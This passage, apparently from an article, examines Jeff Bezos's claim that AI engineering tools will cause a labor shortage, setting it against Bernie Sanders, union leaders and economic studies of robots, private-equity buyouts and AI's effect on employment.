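In May Bezos told CNBC (2026) that the layoffs were "not because of AI". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had likewise blamed the October cuts on the company's culture rather than AI. However, Jassy had told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the office workforce within a few years. *'AI is going to create a labor shortage'* (Gioino, 2026) lists Amazon among the companies that have cited AI as a reason for cuts. Bezos's denial is therefore more convincing about past layoffs than about future ones.

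### The unions and a critic of Sanders

Several union leaders have joined Sanders in attacking AI companies, but they have said little about this plan. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* covered a press conference at which Sanders accused Bezos and other billionaires of wanting to replace human workers. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous." Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, said workers must get their fair share of the profits. He has also been pressing for a 32-hour work week.

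Bezos also expects people to work less, but he thinks they will choose to because goods will be cheap enough. Sanders wants shorter hours with no loss of pay, which would require employers to pass on part of their gains from AI.

How the vehicle buys companies would affect the unions' bargaining power. If it bought all the shares of a unionized company, the union contract would normally stay in force. If it bought only a division's factories and equipment and hired most of the workers, it would have to bargain with the union but generally wouldn't have to accept the old contract. Bezos has talked about buying "parts of companies", so the second case could apply.

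Mark Whittington, who writes mainly about space policy, is one of Sanders's critics. In the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders has launched a war against AI and robotics* (2026), he calls the senator's fears "overwrought" and compares him to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Whittington would rather train people whose jobs are at risk. He concedes that robots will replace many factory workers and drivers, but expects new industries to employ them, as factories once employed people who left farming. He doesn't examine Bezos's plan.

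### How Bezos gets from AI to a labor shortage

Bezos and Bajaj regard invention as the source of wealth and jobs. Bezos told CNBC in June that almost all ideas for new things "never leave somebody's head because they're too hard to do." They argue that if software made engineering faster and cheaper, people would turn many more of those ideas into products. Bajaj said this would create more jobs in engineering and manufacturing, even though factories are already highly automated.

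Bezos also argues that higher productivity would make goods so cheap that some families could live on one income instead of two, and some people would stop working overtime. Employers would then have trouble finding workers, which he calls labor scarcity.

Under the first argument, employers want more workers, while under the second, fewer people want to work, so there could be a labor shortage even if total employment fell. The Miami Herald noticed this and described a future in which the same output takes fewer hours of work. That future might be pleasant, but it doesn't address the problem of someone who wants a job and can't find one.

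The second argument also holds only if the right things become cheap. Housing is the largest expense for most families, and in May Bezos blamed high rents on zoning and slow building permits. Better design software wouldn't change zoning. Bezos suggested that AI could approve or reject a building permit in 10 seconds, but city governments would have to agree to that.

### How many more products it would take

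The Deep Dive's *Bezos Warns AI Could Trigger A Labor Shortage* (2026) says the key question is whether AI reduces the labor in each project faster than it increases the number of projects. For engineers this is a simple multiplication:

E = N × h

E is the total engineer-years of work, N is the number of projects, and h is the engineer-years each project takes. If h falls to a tenth, N has to grow tenfold to keep E the same.

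Bezos accepts that the tools would reduce the labor in each project. In remarks quoted in Newswav's *Jeff Bezos rejects fear that AI will take humans' jobs*, he said that the number of people needed might shrink "by 10x" but that there would be "more than 10x" as many opportunities. In the example he gave Hoffman, 10 engineers do in one year what takes 100 engineers ten years. That reduction would be much harder to offset, because the number of projects would have to grow a hundredfold.

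For instance, a company with 100 engineers might now finish one new engine in ten years. With the tools, the same engineers could split into ten teams of 10 and finish 100 engines in that time. If the company wanted only ten engines, one team could design them all, and the other 90 engineers would have to find other work.

Money could also limit the number of projects. The table uses the milder, tenfold reduction and a hypothetical $100 million project, with half the money for engineers and half for prototypes and tests.

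| | Today | Tools cut engineering only | Tools cut engineering and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, per project | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Prototypes and tests, per project | $50 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| Total per project | $100 million | $55 million | $10 million |
| Projects needed to keep all the engineers busy | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total development budget | $100 million | $550 million | $100 million |

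If testing stays expensive, companies would need to spend five and a half times as much on development to employ the same number of engineers. If testing also gets cheaper, they could keep that many engineers on their existing budgets. So Bezos's argument about jobs depends on the lab's hardest technical promise, that simulations will become good enough to replace most physical tests.

Customers would also have to want the products. Airlines usually buy a new engine model instead of an old one, so ten new models would not mean ten times as many engines sold. But demand has sometimes grown enough to add jobs despite automation. In *AI and Jobs*, James Bessen (2018) found that machines eliminated about 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers rose for decades because cheaper cloth sold so well. Once people had enough cloth,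 further automation cut jobs. Demand for devices nobody has invented yet may grow as demand for cloth did around 1830, but demand for jet engines and valves for existing machines probably will not.

Even if output grows, workers may not share in the gains. Bezos expects lower prices to spread the benefits, and they would help anyone who buys the products. But a machinist who loses a $60,000 job would need far more than cheaper appliances to make up for it. When CNBC asked in May about a universal basic income, Bezos instead proposed abolishing taxes for the lower-earning half of taxpayers. An income tax cut would help people on modest wages but do little for those with no income.

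### What happened when factories bought robots

The best-known study of industrial robots supports part of Sanders's case. In *Robots and Jobs*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, some of which had more of the industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as carmaking. They measured each area's exposure using robot adoption in the same industries in Europe, to avoid mistaking a local slump or boom for the effect of robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4 percent. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, after allowing for the benefits of cheaper goods elsewhere in the country.

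At that rate, eliminating a million jobs would take about 300,000 robots. American companies installed about 34,000 in 2024, so installing that many would take almost nine years at the same pace. The study is relevant if the vehicle buys robots for its factories, but it has almost no bearing on the lab's design software, which could change what a factory makes without replacing anyone on the production line.

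*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, by Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner (2021), used a similar method on German data from 1994 to 2014. It found that robots reduced manufacturing employment but not total employment, because new jobs in services made up for the loss. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employers, often in different roles, while fewer young people started careers in manufacturing. German employees have more say in how companies introduce machines than American employees do, through works councils and seats on company boards, so factory workers in the United States might not get the same protection.

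Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found in *Robots and Firms* (2021) that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by about 10 percent within a few years, while firms that didn't adopt them lost jobs to these more productive competitors. Companies that Bezos buys could therefore hire more people while employment in their industries falls. Lawmakers who asked only about his own factories at a hearing could easily miss the wider decline.

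### What happened after buyouts

The effect of a buyout on jobs depends heavily on the type of company. In *The Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (2019), Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger, Kyle Handley and colleagues compared thousands of American companies bought out from 1980 to 2013 with others of similar size and age in the same industry. In the two years after a buyout, employment fell 13 percent relative to the comparison companies if the target had been listed on a stock exchange, but rose 13 percent if it had been privately owned.

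If the vehicle bought listed companies with 240,000 workers and they followed the same pattern, after two years they would employ about 31,000 fewer people than similar companies. Private companies with the same number of workers would employ about 31,000 more. The engineering and architecture practices in the April reports are mostly private, while many of the large aerospace and chip companies are listed. The phrase "parts of companies" could refer to divisions of larger groups, and Davis and colleagues found that employment also fell after buyers took over such divisions.

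The same research also found that when a private equity firm rapidly increased the number of companies it was buying, employment at those companies grew less, which is discouraging for a $100 billion fund. Productivity generally rose after buyouts, but average pay per worker fell by a little under 2 percent.

These were conventional buyouts, in which the owners relied mainly on debt, new managers and reorganization. The results are a reasonable guide to what might happen if Bezos buys whole companies and runs them as other private equity owners do. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen if he brings in new engineering software, and almost no use for predicting the effects of the small stakes he described in November.

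### Engineers' jobs

The lab's tools would affect engineers first, although Sanders and the unions have focused on factory workers. Economists still have very little evidence about how AI affects the jobs of people who design physical products. Software developers are the closest group they have studied in detail.

In his Fox News article, Sanders cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records for millions of American workers and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed jobs at the same companies. Software development and customer service were among the affected occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar decline.

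Engineering could follow the same pattern. Preparing simulations, for example, is slow work that a company might give to a junior engineer. If an AI agent did it instead, the company might keep its senior engineers, whose judgment it still needs, and hire fewer graduates. It would later have fewer engineers experienced enough to notice the software's mistakes.

By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. It linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, to official records. Danish employers may have been slower to change their hiring, and both studies cover tools much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so neither rules out larger losses now.

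In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data behind *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by its former student Aidan Toner-Rodgers. The paper had reported that an AI tool helped more than 1,000 industrial scientists at one company discover 44 percent more new materials. That finding would have been closer evidence for Bezos's argument, but it is not reliable enough to support it.

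Blue Origin could provide the first test of how the lab's tools affect jobs, since it is already trying them and had about 14,000 employees in May. If it designs rockets faster and keeps hiring engineers, that would be encouraging. But Bezos has paid for much of its growth by selling Amazon shares, so it can hire people without first finding customers for more rockets, as an ordinary engine maker would have to do for its engines.
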